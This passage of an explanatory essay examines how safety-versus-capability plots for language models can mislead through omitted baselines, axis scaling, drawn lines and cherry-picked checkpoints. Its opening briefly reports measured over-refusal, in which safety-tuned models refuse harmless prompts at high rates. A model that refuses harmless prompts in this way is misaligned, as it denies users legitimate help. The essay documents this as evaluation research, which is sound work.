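DER dominates SafeInstr and SafeLoRA, and leaving it off the plot would put SafeInstr on the frontier. In the corresponding tests on school mathematics and on judging film reviews, DER dominated none of the three, so there is a stronger case for including it than for calling it the best.

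DER also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, which this table leaves out. After the programming task, the DER model refused 16.1% of them, compared with 0.9% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested two ingredients of replay separately and found that over-refusal depends heavily on which one a developer uses. Training Mistral on written refusals and safe answers lowered its attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points compared with the original model, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on a hard test. Matching the original model's outputs, as DER does, lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. A simple baseline therefore needs as much scrutiny on both axes as the method it is used to check.

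Random choice is another baseline that plots tend to lack. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers, which save money by sending each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly. It compared 14 router configurations with a program that picks at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. The routers were all less accurate than the random program, by between 1 and 10.5 points, though the smallest gap was within the margin of error. On a chart with only the routers, at least one of them would still have been on the frontier, because a frontier is made up of the best systems on the chart.

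If the random program picks one model with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, its expected score on each axis is the weighted average of the two models' scores. Varying p can place it anywhere on the straight line between them. In the running example, a service could send 37.5% of requests to S and the rest to Q. Its expected attack success rate would be 0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 4 = 10, the same as M's. Its expected K3 score would be 0.375 × 78 + 0.625 × 55 = 63.6, compared with 60 for M. So even if R is missing and M is on the K3 frontier, a random mixture of S and Q beats M on K3 at the same attack success rate. On K1, M leads the mixture by a quarter of a point, 84 to 83.75.

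This is useful for comparison but may not work as a product, because the calculation assumes one try per request. An attacker who could repeat the request would eventually reach S, the least safe model.

### Unprocessing: a baseline that matched everything

The best-documented case of researchers underrating a baseline comes from algorithmic fairness. A program that decides on loans, for example, may give each applicant a score and accept everyone above a threshold. Even if the program is accurate overall, it may make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. Postprocessing, a method from 2016, leaves the program as it is and sets a separate threshold for each group so that the error rates match. Hundreds of later papers proposed more complicated methods, which change the training data or the training itself, and claimed to improve on postprocessing.

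In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested those claims by training 11,000 models on 11 tasks. Ten tasks used US census survey data: five predictions, such as income and employment, each made once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh used a survey of medical spending. For each task, they combined standard learning algorithms with fairness methods in 20 ways and trained each combination with 50 randomly chosen settings.

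Their trade-off plots show accuracy on one axis and unfairness on the other. They compared the groups on two rates: how often the program outputs yes when yes is correct, and how often it outputs yes when yes is wrong. The measure of unfairness, called the violation, is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, so a violation of zero means the groups have equal error rates.

Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. The first is comparing methods built on unequal predictors. A new method may score higher than postprocessing only because its underlying predictor is better. The second is comparing methods that remove different amounts of the gap. Researchers usually set postprocessing to remove all of it, while the rival methods left some. Removing the whole gap reduces accuracy more, so postprocessing looked worse than it would have if it had left the same amount.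 Cruz and Hardt worked out how to make postprocessing leave any chosen amount of the gap, so its results can be plotted as a curve rather than a single point.

Unprocessing deals with the unequal starting points. In an invented example, model A has 82% accuracy and a violation of 0.30, while model B, which had fairness training, has 79% accuracy and a violation of 0.05. Neither dominates the other. To unprocess B, the tester keeps its scores for each person but resets the group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose B then reaches 81%. A is still more accurate when neither model has a fairness constraint, so its underlying scores are probably more informative. The tester then postprocesses A until its violation is also 0.05. If A still has 80% accuracy, it dominates B. Cruz and Hardt show a real pair of models from the income task that follows this pattern.

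For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, chose the most accurate one without looking at fairness, and postprocessed it to every level of violation in steps of 0.01. On all 11 tasks, the resulting curve matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. Fairness methods still helped on three of the five main census tasks, where the most accurate model after unprocessing came from one of them. The method had produced better scores, and the thresholds then set the level of violation.

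Some caution is warranted because Hardt is one of the inventors of postprocessing and the margin of error was wide on the medical data. Theorists have also constructed cases in which postprocessing is not the best option, though none turned up among the 11,000 models. And Cruz and Hardt had to leave out many fairness methods because no usable code existed, so their own comparison has gaps. They acknowledge this by limiting their main claim to the methods they were "feasibly able to evaluate". The result is still strong because they searched for good settings for the competing methods but not for postprocessing.

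Both errors also apply to safety training. A method's position on a trade-off plot depends not only on its quality but also on the model it started from and how strictly its makers set it to refuse. A fair test applies every method to the same starting model and varies the strictness of each to get a curve. It also includes an adjustable baseline, such as the original model behind a filter that blocks requests above some danger score. Yuan and colleagues' controlled pair used the same starting model, but it had only one trained model per method, so it could not show how the two methods compare at other levels of strictness.

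The finding itself does not carry over to language models, so it doesn't show that a simple filter can match every kind of safety training. Cruz and Hardt studied tables of data about people and did not test text or images. Their explanation is that standard algorithms predict such data about as well as anyone can, and that adjusting the thresholds of a nearly perfect predictor is known to be nearly optimal. A language model writes an answer instead of comparing one score with a threshold, and moving a threshold can't undo its safety training. Unlike survey respondents, attackers also change their requests in response to a defence.

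### How often researchers leave rivals out

*What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) counted how many earlier pruning methods each of 81 papers compared its own method with. Pruning removes parameters from a neural network to make it smaller or faster, usually with some loss of accuracy, so its plots have the same form as plots of safety against capability. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with an earlier pruning method, another quarter compared with only one, and nearly all compared with three or fewer. Many still claimed to advance the state of the art, and dozens of methods had never appeared in any later paper's comparison.

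Comparing a new method with just one rival can be enough if that rival is known to dominate all earlier methods. But Blalock and colleagues explain that pruning had no clear leader. The pruning papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers, so readers couldn't compare results across papers either. Most papers also gave at most three points for each trade-off curve, and often only one.

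Blalock and colleagues then pruned hundreds of networks themselves, and ran into the problem of unequal starting points that Cruz and Hardt later described in fairness research. They trained two copies of one network with different learning rates and pruned each copy by two methods. The worse method could appear better if the two methods were compared on different copies, even when only the change in accuracy was reported. They also plotted pruned networks from many papers beside newer, unpruned designs, and found that pruning an old design rarely beat switching to a better one, which a plot of pruned networks alone would not have shown.

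They recommended that researchers:

- plot the whole trade-off curve beside the curves of competing methods, with at least five points on each;
- test on at least three combinations of dataset and network, including large modern ones;
- include the original, unpruned model as a control;
- use the same code for all methods as far as possible, and report the variation between runs.

This count is now old, and it covers networks that classified images. There doesn't seem to be a similar count for safety training or jailbreak defences. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), comes closest. It reviews how researchers test attacks and defences but doesn't count the competing models in each paper. It helps explain why there may be few. Many researchers test on a small selection of prompts, sometimes as few as 40, and often don't document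 how they chose them. Anyone who wants to add a competing model to a plot therefore can't just copy its published score, and often has to rerun or even retrain the model.

Testing rival defences can take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its usual settings. Running it on 100 prompts against ten rival defences would take 256 million passes. They also found that many defence papers report general capability but not over-refusal, so a later plot with over-refusal on one axis can't use those papers' results. If researchers reported results on complete public datasets, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, including more rivals would take less compute.

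### Good reasons for an omission, and what to disclose

Cost is one of several legitimate reasons for leaving a model out. The tester may have no access to it, or the provider's terms of use may restrict automated attacks. The model may have come out after the tests. It may be irrelevant to the intended users, for example if they need a model that runs on their own computers.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tests two existing defences against harmful fine-tuning and acknowledges several newer ones claimed to be better. It gives three reasons for leaving those out: none came with a public model, many were unpublished papers that its authors found only after submitting their own, and harmful fine-tuning can defeat all of them. The lack of public models is a good reason. The last reason would be weak for a trade-off plot, since a defence that eventually fails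 may still be better than the ones on the chart.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that it left out a method called SaLoRA because SaLoRA did consistently worse than all the other baselines in the paper's own tests. If those tests were right, the omission can't have changed the frontier, since other plotted methods dominated SaLoRA. But a poor result can also mean the reproduction went wrong or used unsuitable settings. Plotting SaLoRA with a note would have let readers judge the result for themselves.

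A developer that leaves models out should state the rule it used and the date it applied, such as "all models available to the public on 1 October 2026 that cost less than a given price". It should name the strongest models that the rule excludes and explain any omission the rule doesn't cover. It should also name the models on the plot. Meta's report on Llama 3 plots competitors without naming them, which makes it hard to tell whether the strongest ones are included. Any claim based on the plot should cover only the models compared.

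A missing model's capability score is often enough to tell whether leaving it out matters. No model with a K1 score below 84 can dominate M on the K1 plot, so omitting it is harmless even if nobody has measured its attack success rate. If a missing model scores 90 on K1, M's place on the frontier depends on that model's attack success rate, which the developer doesn't have, and the caption should mention this. Capability scores are usually public, and independent trackers now cover dozens of models, so a reader can list the models that might dominate M in a few minutes.

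## Logarithmic scales, cut axes and drawn lines

Even after a developer has chosen its benchmarks and included every relevant competitor, the way it draws the chart can change how good each model looks, though not which models are on the frontier.

The frontier depends only on how the models rank on each axis. Suppose the chart's maker rescales the safety axis with a function f that preserves order, so that f(a) < f(b) exactly when a < b, and rescales the capability axis with a similar function g. To check whether one model dominates another, we compare their attack success rates, A, and their capability scores, K. Replacing A with f(A) and K with g(K) changes neither comparison, so every dominance relation stays the same and the frontier has the same members.

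Using a logarithmic scale or starting an axis at 60 instead of 0 keeps the scores in the same order, so the frontier doesn't change. Plotting the share of failed attacks instead of the attack success rate reverses the order, but it also reverses which direction is better, so the frontier again stays the same. Rounding can change the frontier by turning two different scores into a tie. Cutting an axis so short that a model falls off the chart can also change it, because this removes the model from the comparison.

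### What stretching an axis changes

Three invented models have attack success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% and capability scores of 50, 70 and 90. With the rate on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, the best corner of the plot is the top left. On linear axes, the step from the 0.1% model to the 1% model adds 20 points of capability and 0.9 percentage points of attack success, or about 22 points of capability per percentage point. The step to the 10% model adds another 20 points of capability but 9 percentage points of attack success, or about 2.2 points of capability per percentage point. The line through the models therefore climbs steeply and then flattens, bulging towards the best corner, and the 1% model at the bend looks like the obvious choice.

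On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Each step in the example is tenfold, so the three models lie on a straight line and none stands out. On linear axes, a straight line from the 0.1% model to the 10% model passes through a capability of 53.6 at a rate of 1%, so the middle model is 16.4 points above it. On the logarithmic chart, the line between the same two models passes through 70, the middle model's score.

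The effect of a logarithmic axis also depends on which number is plotted. The shares of failed attacks for these models are 99.9%, 99% and 90%. On a logarithmic axis, the second gap is still about ten times the first, and the bulge is almost the same as on a linear axis.

Some people summarise a plot by each model's distance from the best corner, but this distance depends even more on how the plot is drawn. In the running example with K2 as the capability score, all five models are on the frontier. The table below gives their distances from the best corner after rescaling each axis to run from 0 to 1. "Cut" axes cover only the range of the data, from 2% to 20% and from 60 to 92. "Full" axes run from 0% to 20% and from 0 to 100.

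| Model | Linear, cut axes | Linear, full axes | Logarithmic rate, cut axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| M | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| S | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

M is closest to the best corner on the cut linear axes, but Q is closest on the other two charts. A developer's claim that M "comes closest to the ideal" would depend as much on the axes as on M.

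The area under the frontier, the part of the chart that at least one model dominates, has the same weakness. The five models cover 60% of the chart on the cut linear axes and 42% when the rate is on a logarithmic scale. The percentage by which a developer claims a new model increased this area therefore depends on the scale and on where the axes end.

### For and against a logarithmic axis

The best reason to use a logarithmic axis is that dangerous failures are often rare. On a linear axis from 0% to 100%, points at 0.1% and 1% almost touch, but if people send a million harmful requests, a model with the lower rate fulfils 1,000 of them and a model with the higher rate fulfils 10,000. A logarithmic axis also suits questions about how many tries an attacker needs. If each try succeeds independently, the average is 1,000 tries at a rate of 0.1%, 100 at 1% and 10 at 10%. *How People Understand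 Risk Matrices* argues more generally that logarithmic scales help people compare risks that span several orders of magnitude.

The same million requests also show why a linear axis can be useful. Models with rates of 9% and 10% fulfil 90,000 and 100,000 of them, a difference of 10,000. The difference between models at 0.1% and 1% is smaller, at 9,000, yet a logarithmic axis makes that gap about twenty times as wide. So a linear axis is better for showing the total number of harmful answers, and a logarithmic one for showing how much harder one model is to attack than another.

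A logarithmic axis can also enlarge differences that come from chance. If a tester makes 200 attacks on each of two models, and one attack succeeds against the first model and two succeed against the second, the success rates are 0.5% and 1%. On the chart, these are as far apart as rates of 10% and 20%.

Zero has no logarithm, so if attack success is on a logarithmic axis, the chart's maker has to leave out a model that resisted every attack or give it an invented rate. Choosing 0.01% instead of 0.1% extends the model's lead by one tenfold step on the axis. Leaving the model out can change the frontier. For example, LAT had a FlipAttack success rate of 0.0% and dominated Coalson and Hong's method on that measure and general accuracy. If LAT disappeared from a logarithmic plot of the two methods, theirs would be alone on the frontier. A separate strip at the edge of the chart, labelled "0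 of 200", would keep such a model visible without inventing a rate.

Readers also misunderstand logarithmic scales. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed the same curve of COVID-19 deaths to 1,087 US residents on a logarithmic axis and to 987 on a linear one. They then asked which of two weeks had the larger increase in deaths. Their summary for a general audience, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 84% of the linear group. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so many people probably read a flatter curve as a smaller increase. On a similar question about an invented infection, the original paper's regression implies that about 10% of the logarithmic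 group answered correctly, compared with 92% of the linear group. The two groups were about equally confident.

Experts do better but still often misread logarithmic axes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. By their overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted graphs correctly when the axes were linear, and 56% did when both axes were logarithmic. Graphs with two logarithmic axes are probably harder to read than a trade-off plot with one.

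*ChartAttack* (2026) found in a reading experiment that an inappropriate logarithmic scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.12. A reader with an 80% chance of answering correctly from a sound chart would drop to about 33%.

It's less clear that the scale changes people's policy preferences. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians and found that the scale made essentially no difference to their support for confinement. Romano and colleagues did report effects on worry and policy preferences, but their evidence for these is much weaker than their evidence on comprehension. The effects became statistically significant only after adjusting for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph.

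The questions also made the linear scale somewhat easier to use, because they asked about absolute increases. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic scales gave people a more intuitive sense of where an exponential curve was heading. Romano and colleagues found the opposite when people forecast deaths one week ahead, perhaps because US deaths were no longer growing exponentially by then.

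None of these experiments used a plot of AI models, but someone who misreads a logarithmic safety axis in the same way will think that going from 0.1% to 1% adds as many harmful answers as going from 1% to 10%, when it adds a tenth as many. Romano and colleagues suggest that media outlets at least show both scales, and developers could easily do the same.

### Cut axes

On K1, R scores 88 and M scores 84. The gap takes up 4% of an axis that runs from 0 to 100, and 20% of one that runs from 70 to 90. Both axes show the scores correctly, but R's lead looks five times as large on the second.

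Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, tested how cutting the y-axis affects readers in three experiments with 40, 32 and 25 people. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how large or how rapid the change was in simple charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%. In the 40-person experiment, starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36. Bar charts and line charts gave similar results, although many guides forbid cut axes only for bars.

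In the 32-person experiment, visual signs of the cut, such as a break in the axis and bars, did not significantly reduce the effect. In the 25-person experiment, participants first had to estimate the values. Cutting the axis did not make them misjudge the difference between the values, but they still rated that difference as larger.

Other experiments had similar results. *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015) tested four misleading chart designs on online participants. According to a summary by Correll and colleagues, people rated differences in bar charts as greater when the axis did not start at zero. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found the effect in 83.5% of participants across five studies, and it persisted after the researchers taught people about it.

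Most of this research is on bars and lines, while a trade-off plot is a scatter plot. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that did use scatter plots. The experimenters changed the limits of the vertical axis so that the same points sat higher or lower, and participants rated the quantities as greater when the points were near the top. With an upside-down axis the ratings reversed, so what mattered was the position relative to the ends of the axis. On K1, M's score of 84 would sit 70% of the way up an axis from 70 to 90, but only 40% of the way up one from 80 to 90. (The second axis would also cut P off the chart.)

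Some studies found little or no effect. Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, ran a randomised trial in which a line chart with a cut axis changed neither people's opinions of a trend nor their estimates of it. *ChartAttack* found no significant effect on correct answers either, but its odds ratio of 1.11 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 5.15, so the effect could still be large in either direction.

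Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, tested how accurately people read pairs of bars. Cutting the axis did not affect how well participants compared or estimated differences, but it could impair their judgement of percentage changes. For example, if one company's model improves from 40 to 60 and another's from 30 to 44, the gains are 50% and 47%. On an axis that starts at 25, however, the first company's bar slightly more than doubles in height, while the second's almost quadruples. Cuts like this, which make the smaller percentage change look larger, were very likely to impair participants' judgement. With other cuts, participants did about as well as with a full axis.

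These results are mostly compatible, because people can read two scores correctly from a cut axis and still think the difference is important. The evidence that this happens is fairly good, but the effect is modest, an increase of 0.36 on a five-point scale.

Axes that start at zero can also mislead. Correll and colleagues give the example of a temperature chart that started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit and made global warming almost invisible. A full axis can hide an important difference between models in the same way. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, count an axis range as misleading if it is too narrow or too broad for the real trend. Very wide axes can also make a trade-off look more regular than it is. In an older experiment that Correll and colleagues cite, people judged the correlation in a scatter plot to be stronger when the axes extended far beyond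 the data.

Correll and colleagues conclude that a designer must decide how large a difference should look. For a trade-off plot, the developer can explain what a gap means in practice, for example how many more programming tasks out of 100 a user can expect the better model to complete.

### Lines between the models

Many trade-off plots join the frontier models with a line, which suggests that the combinations of safety and capability along it are available. This is partly justified on linear axes, because choosing at random between two models gives average scores on the straight line between them. On a logarithmic axis, those averages lie on a curve.

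If a service sends half its requests to the 0.1% model and half to the 10% model from the three-point example, its expected capability is 70 and its expected attack success rate is (0.1 + 10)/2 = 5.05%. But a straight line between the two models on the logarithmic chart passes through 1% at a capability of 70, which is about a fifth of the true rate.

This happens for any two models with different rates above zero. If the rates are a and b, the midpoint of the straight line between them on a logarithmic axis is their geometric mean, √(ab). An even mixture of the models has their arithmetic mean, (a + b)/2, which is always larger. The same holds for uneven mixtures, so the line always makes the mixture look safer than it is.

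In the example, a real model happens to have a rate of 1% at a capability of 70, but there is no model between the 1% and 10% models. The line shows a rate of 3.2% at a capability of 80, while an even mixture of those two models has a rate of 5.5%.

The line can also make a model look worse than it is. On K1, M narrowly beats the random mixture of Q and S that has the same attack success rate. If the maker switches to a logarithmic axis and draws a straight line from Q to S, the line passes through 85.7 at that rate. M scores 84, so it lies below the line, and a reader may conclude that some combination of Q and S beats M, although no random mixture does.

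A smooth curve through the frontier models can mislead on linear axes too, because parts of it may bulge beyond the straight lines between neighbouring models. The most cautious option is a staircase. With the rate on the horizontal axis, the staircase stays at one model's capability score until it reaches the next model's rate, then rises to that model's score. For every point on the staircase, some actual model does at least as well on both measures.

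A staircase may understate what a developer could do by combining models. A program that recognised dangerous requests and sent only those to the safest model could do better than any random mixture. But someone would have to build and test that program before plotting its results. A line is more informative when it joins several tested settings of one adjustable model, because the gaps between the points are shorter.

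### Diagonals, benchmark points and shaded corners

A few diagrams also give meaning to a particular angle or region. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory propose that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which they represent as a 45° line on a chart of the two. They argue that AI development has fallen well below the line, with capability advancing much faster than safety. They place "red lines" for catastrophic risks farther to the lower right, with a "yellow line" for early warnings before them.

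"The same rate" has no meaning until the two axes share a unit, and the law as stated doesn't specify one. Suppose a new model raises benchmark accuracy from 40% to 60% and the share of failed attacks from 90% to 99%. Capability has gained 20 percentage points and safety 9, so progress falls below the diagonal. But wrong answers have fallen by a third and successful attacks by nine tenths, so the same progress lies above the diagonal if the axes measure the proportional reduction in failures.

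A 45° diagonal makes sense when both axes show the same quantity, such as each person's score before and after a treatment. Points on the diagonal then represent no change. *Within-subject confidence intervals for pairwise differences in scatter plots* recommends equal scaling on both axes for such paired observations. Safety and capability are different quantities. A researcher could rescale each axis by how much current models vary on it, but the diagonal would then move whenever someone added a model.

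Yang and colleagues offer the law as a guiding principle and allow some deviation from the line, so it should not be judged as a measurement. Their advice that safety should keep up with capability is reasonable even without the diagonal. Their red lines also include specific behaviours, such as autonomous replication and helping to develop weapons, which testers can look for without measuring a model's distance from the diagonal.

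Even on one axis, equal distances may not represent equal progress. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, so how much an improvement raises the score depends on which tasks the designers included. Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points could mean a model has become much better at mathematics, or has learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems.

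Lizka was writing about plots of progress over time and says she has no background in benchmarking, but the argument also applies to trade-off plots. Drawing a frontier requires only the order of the scores, which she considers more reliable than their size, though not always reliable. A claim such as "twice the safety gain for half the capability loss" is meaningful only if a one-point difference represents the same amount everywhere on a given scale. She is more comfortable with measures that have natural units, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

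Shaded quadrants have a similar problem with arbitrary boundaries. Artificial Analysis has marked a "most attractive quadrant" in green on many of its charts. In the blog post *Minding your Quadrants*, BigStupidJellyfish (2025) objects that there is no reason to think the middle of an axis separates good models from bad ones. On a chart of intelligence against model size, the green area covered sizes below about 400 billion parameters, and no model fell inside it. Someone with a single consumer graphics card would need a model of about 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the best of those could lie well outside the green area. The post recommends looking at the whole Pareto frontier instead.

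The running example has the same problem. If the maker cuts the axes of the K2 plot to the data and divides each in the middle, the boundaries are a rate of 11% and a score of 76. R and M fall in the best quadrant, and the other three frontier models do not. If the rate axis is logarithmic, the middle of its range from 2% to 20% is 6.3%, and the best quadrant is empty. Shading can also give a dominated model the same status as the one that dominates it, as on K1, where dividing the linear axes in the middle puts both M and R in the best quadrant.

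A shaded region is more useful if its boundaries come from a stated requirement. A buyer who needs an attack success rate of at most 5% and a K2 score of at least 70 can shade the region that meets both limits, and Q will be the only model in it, whatever scale the axes use.

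## Plotting one favourable checkpoint

Each point on a trade-off plot stands for one saved version of a model, called a checkpoint. A developer usually has many to choose from, because it saves checkpoints at intervals during training and may also repeat the training with different settings or a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples.

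In the running example, suppose M's developer has another checkpoint with an attack success rate of 7 and scores of 83, 85 and 59 on K1, K2 and K3. It scores one point lower than M on each capability benchmark, but its attack success rate is three points lower. Unlike M, it is slightly safer than R, whose rate is 8, so R can't dominate it. Only P and Q are safer, and the new checkpoint outscores both on all three benchmarks. It is therefore on the frontier whichever benchmark the plot uses, while M was there only on K2. On K2, the new checkpoint also dominates R, which removes R from the frontier.

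The figures in this example have no sampling error, so the alternative really is safer, and a developer that releases it can fairly plot it. Plotting the alternative but releasing M would be misleading. So would combining the safety score of one checkpoint with the capability score of the other, because no model has both a rate of 7 and a K1 score of 84. Real scores do have sampling error, so the checkpoint with the best score probably also benefited more than most from luck.

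### Why the best of several scores is too good

Suppose a developer tests k equally good checkpoints, and each score has a standard error of s. If all of them answer the same prompts, they share some of their luck, since an unusually easy set of prompts lowers every checkpoint's attack success rate. The error of checkpoint i can be written as:

error_i = s × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E_i)

Z is the shared luck and E_i is the checkpoint's own luck, all drawn independently from a standard normal curve. The correlation between any two errors is then ρ. Picking the best checkpoint can't take advantage of Z, because every checkpoint has the same Z. It only picks out the most favourable E_i. As Z averages zero, the best score exceeds the truth by:

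expected excess = s × √(1 − ρ) × e_k

Here e_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

For a failure rate p measured on n prompts, s is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, s is 1.7 percentage points. Picking the best checkpoint then lowers the reported rate by the following amounts:

| Checkpoints tested | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
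|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

If M's true rate is 10% and its developer picks the best of ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the reported rate will average about 7.3%. That is lower than R's 8%, so M would often reach the K1 frontier by luck alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is 8.1%, slightly too high to beat R. Using four times as many prompts would halve every number in the table.

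Checkpoints are rarely all equally good, so part of the gain is usually real. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation t and the errors are independent, then on average a share t²/(t² + s²) of the best-looking checkpoint's apparent lead is real. If t and s are both 1.7 points, the best-looking of ten checkpoints appears to be 3.8 points better than the average checkpoint but is really about 1.9 points better.

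*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared a formula of this kind with real results. The experiments used a program that tries different instructions for a language model and keeps those with the best validation score. In four experiments, the formula predicted that the winning scores would be too high by 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points, and they were actually too high by 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. The formula is roughly right about the size of the error, but it can overpredict when a test is so small that several candidates tie for first place. One of the validation sets had only 16 items.

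### Picking on two axes at once

If a developer picks the safest of several equally capable checkpoints, the capability score of its choice is still unbiased, provided the errors on the two axes are unrelated. Picking on both axes splits the upward bias between them. Suppose the developer measures each score in standard errors and picks the checkpoint with the highest sum. With ten checkpoints and independent errors, each of the chosen checkpoint's scores is too high by an average of 1.54/√2, or 1.09 standard errors. That is less than the bias from picking on one axis, but the point still moves the same total distance, diagonally towards the corner of the plot where safety and capability are both highest.

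Luck also has more ways to put a model on the frontier than to give it a high score on one particular axis. Suppose R is truly better than M by one standard error on both axes, and R's scores are exact. The chances that at least one of M's checkpoints supports a given claim are:

| Claim | One checkpoint | Ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| M is safer than R | 16% | 82% |
| R does not dominate M | 29% | 97% |
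| M dominates R | 2.5% | 23% |

These figures assume that all errors are independent, so they are upper limits for checkpoints that share prompts. They suggest that a claim to be on the frontier deserves more suspicion than a claim to dominate a named rival, at least when the developer had many checkpoints and the gaps are small.

Researchers who study optimisation with several goals know this problem well. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) describes an algorithm's search for the best trade-offs on a standard test problem with random noise added. The solutions it kept had measured values better than their true averages, typically by more than the standard deviation of the noise, and some were in fact clearly dominated by others. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, notes that a person choosing from noisy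 results may pick a dominated option over the one that dominates it.

### Evidence from capability leaderboards

The best evidence about selection among AI models comes from leaderboards of capability or popularity. None of the studies in this part measured safety.

Some of the effect occurs even if every developer submits a single checkpoint, because the top-ranked model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this luck for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and reranking 173 models. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points were due to luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so many of those rises were smaller than the estimated error. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half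 of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Models on the frontier of a trade-off plot are also selected for their good scores, so they are probably somewhat worse than they look.

Testing many variants in private adds to this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the voting site Chatbot Arena, found that the site let some companies test several private variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The private variants' scores are not public, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they gained from the choice.

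Singh and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, entering the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model under two names. These entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different checkpoints of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Only luck can explain the 17-point gap between the identical entries, and the gap is about the size one would expect. Each score had a margin of error of around 21 points, and if that is a 95% interval, two identical entries will differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap is harder to interpret because it mixes luck with real differences between the checkpoints. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the site publish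 every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much a developer could gain from luck alone by reporting the best of 27 variants. He resampled 4,676 Arena comparisons, with a median of 163 per model, and expressed the gain in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. He also projected the gain to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site:

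| Who judges the answers | Gain from best of 27, 163 votes per model | Projected gain, 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One language model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three language models and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With human voters, collecting more votes removes most of the gain. So if Meta's private variants received thousands of votes each, luck probably contributed little, and any large gain came from real differences in how much voters liked them. In Messing's analysis, most of the gain remains when a single language model is the judge, because extra votes can't reduce the error from the choice of judge and prompt. Safety plots often rely on one automated judge. When they do, the standard error from the number of prompts alone is too small to use as s in the formula.

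Readers rarely know how many variants a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore plot a sensitivity curve, which shows the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still be statistically significant. The horizontal axis shows the lowest correlation that a reader is willing to assume between the scores of any two hidden variants. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead remains significant as long as the developer tested no more than 17 variants and every pair was correlated at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer actually tested.

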